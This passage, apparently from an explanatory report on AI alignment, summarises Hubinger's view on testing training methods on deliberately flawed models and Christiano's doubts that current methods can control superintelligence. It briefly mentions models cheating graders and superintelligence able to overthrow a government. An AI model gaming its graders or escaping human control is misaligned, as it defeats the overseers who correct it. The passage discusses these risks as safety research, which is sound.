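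At that time, people still did much of the reviewing during alignment training. Hubinger expects developers will eventually need a training process they can trust even when they can't check the result. He suspects the best evidence for such a process will come from first trying it on models that researchers have deliberately given flaws, since they know what the flaws are and can tell whether the training fixed them.

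Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* and recently joined OpenAI's board, is also unsure that current methods will be enough. He thinks better graders and fixes for cheating will help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The hope is that AI will find a solution while rapidly speeding up its own development. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, which would leave people very little time to check that solution.
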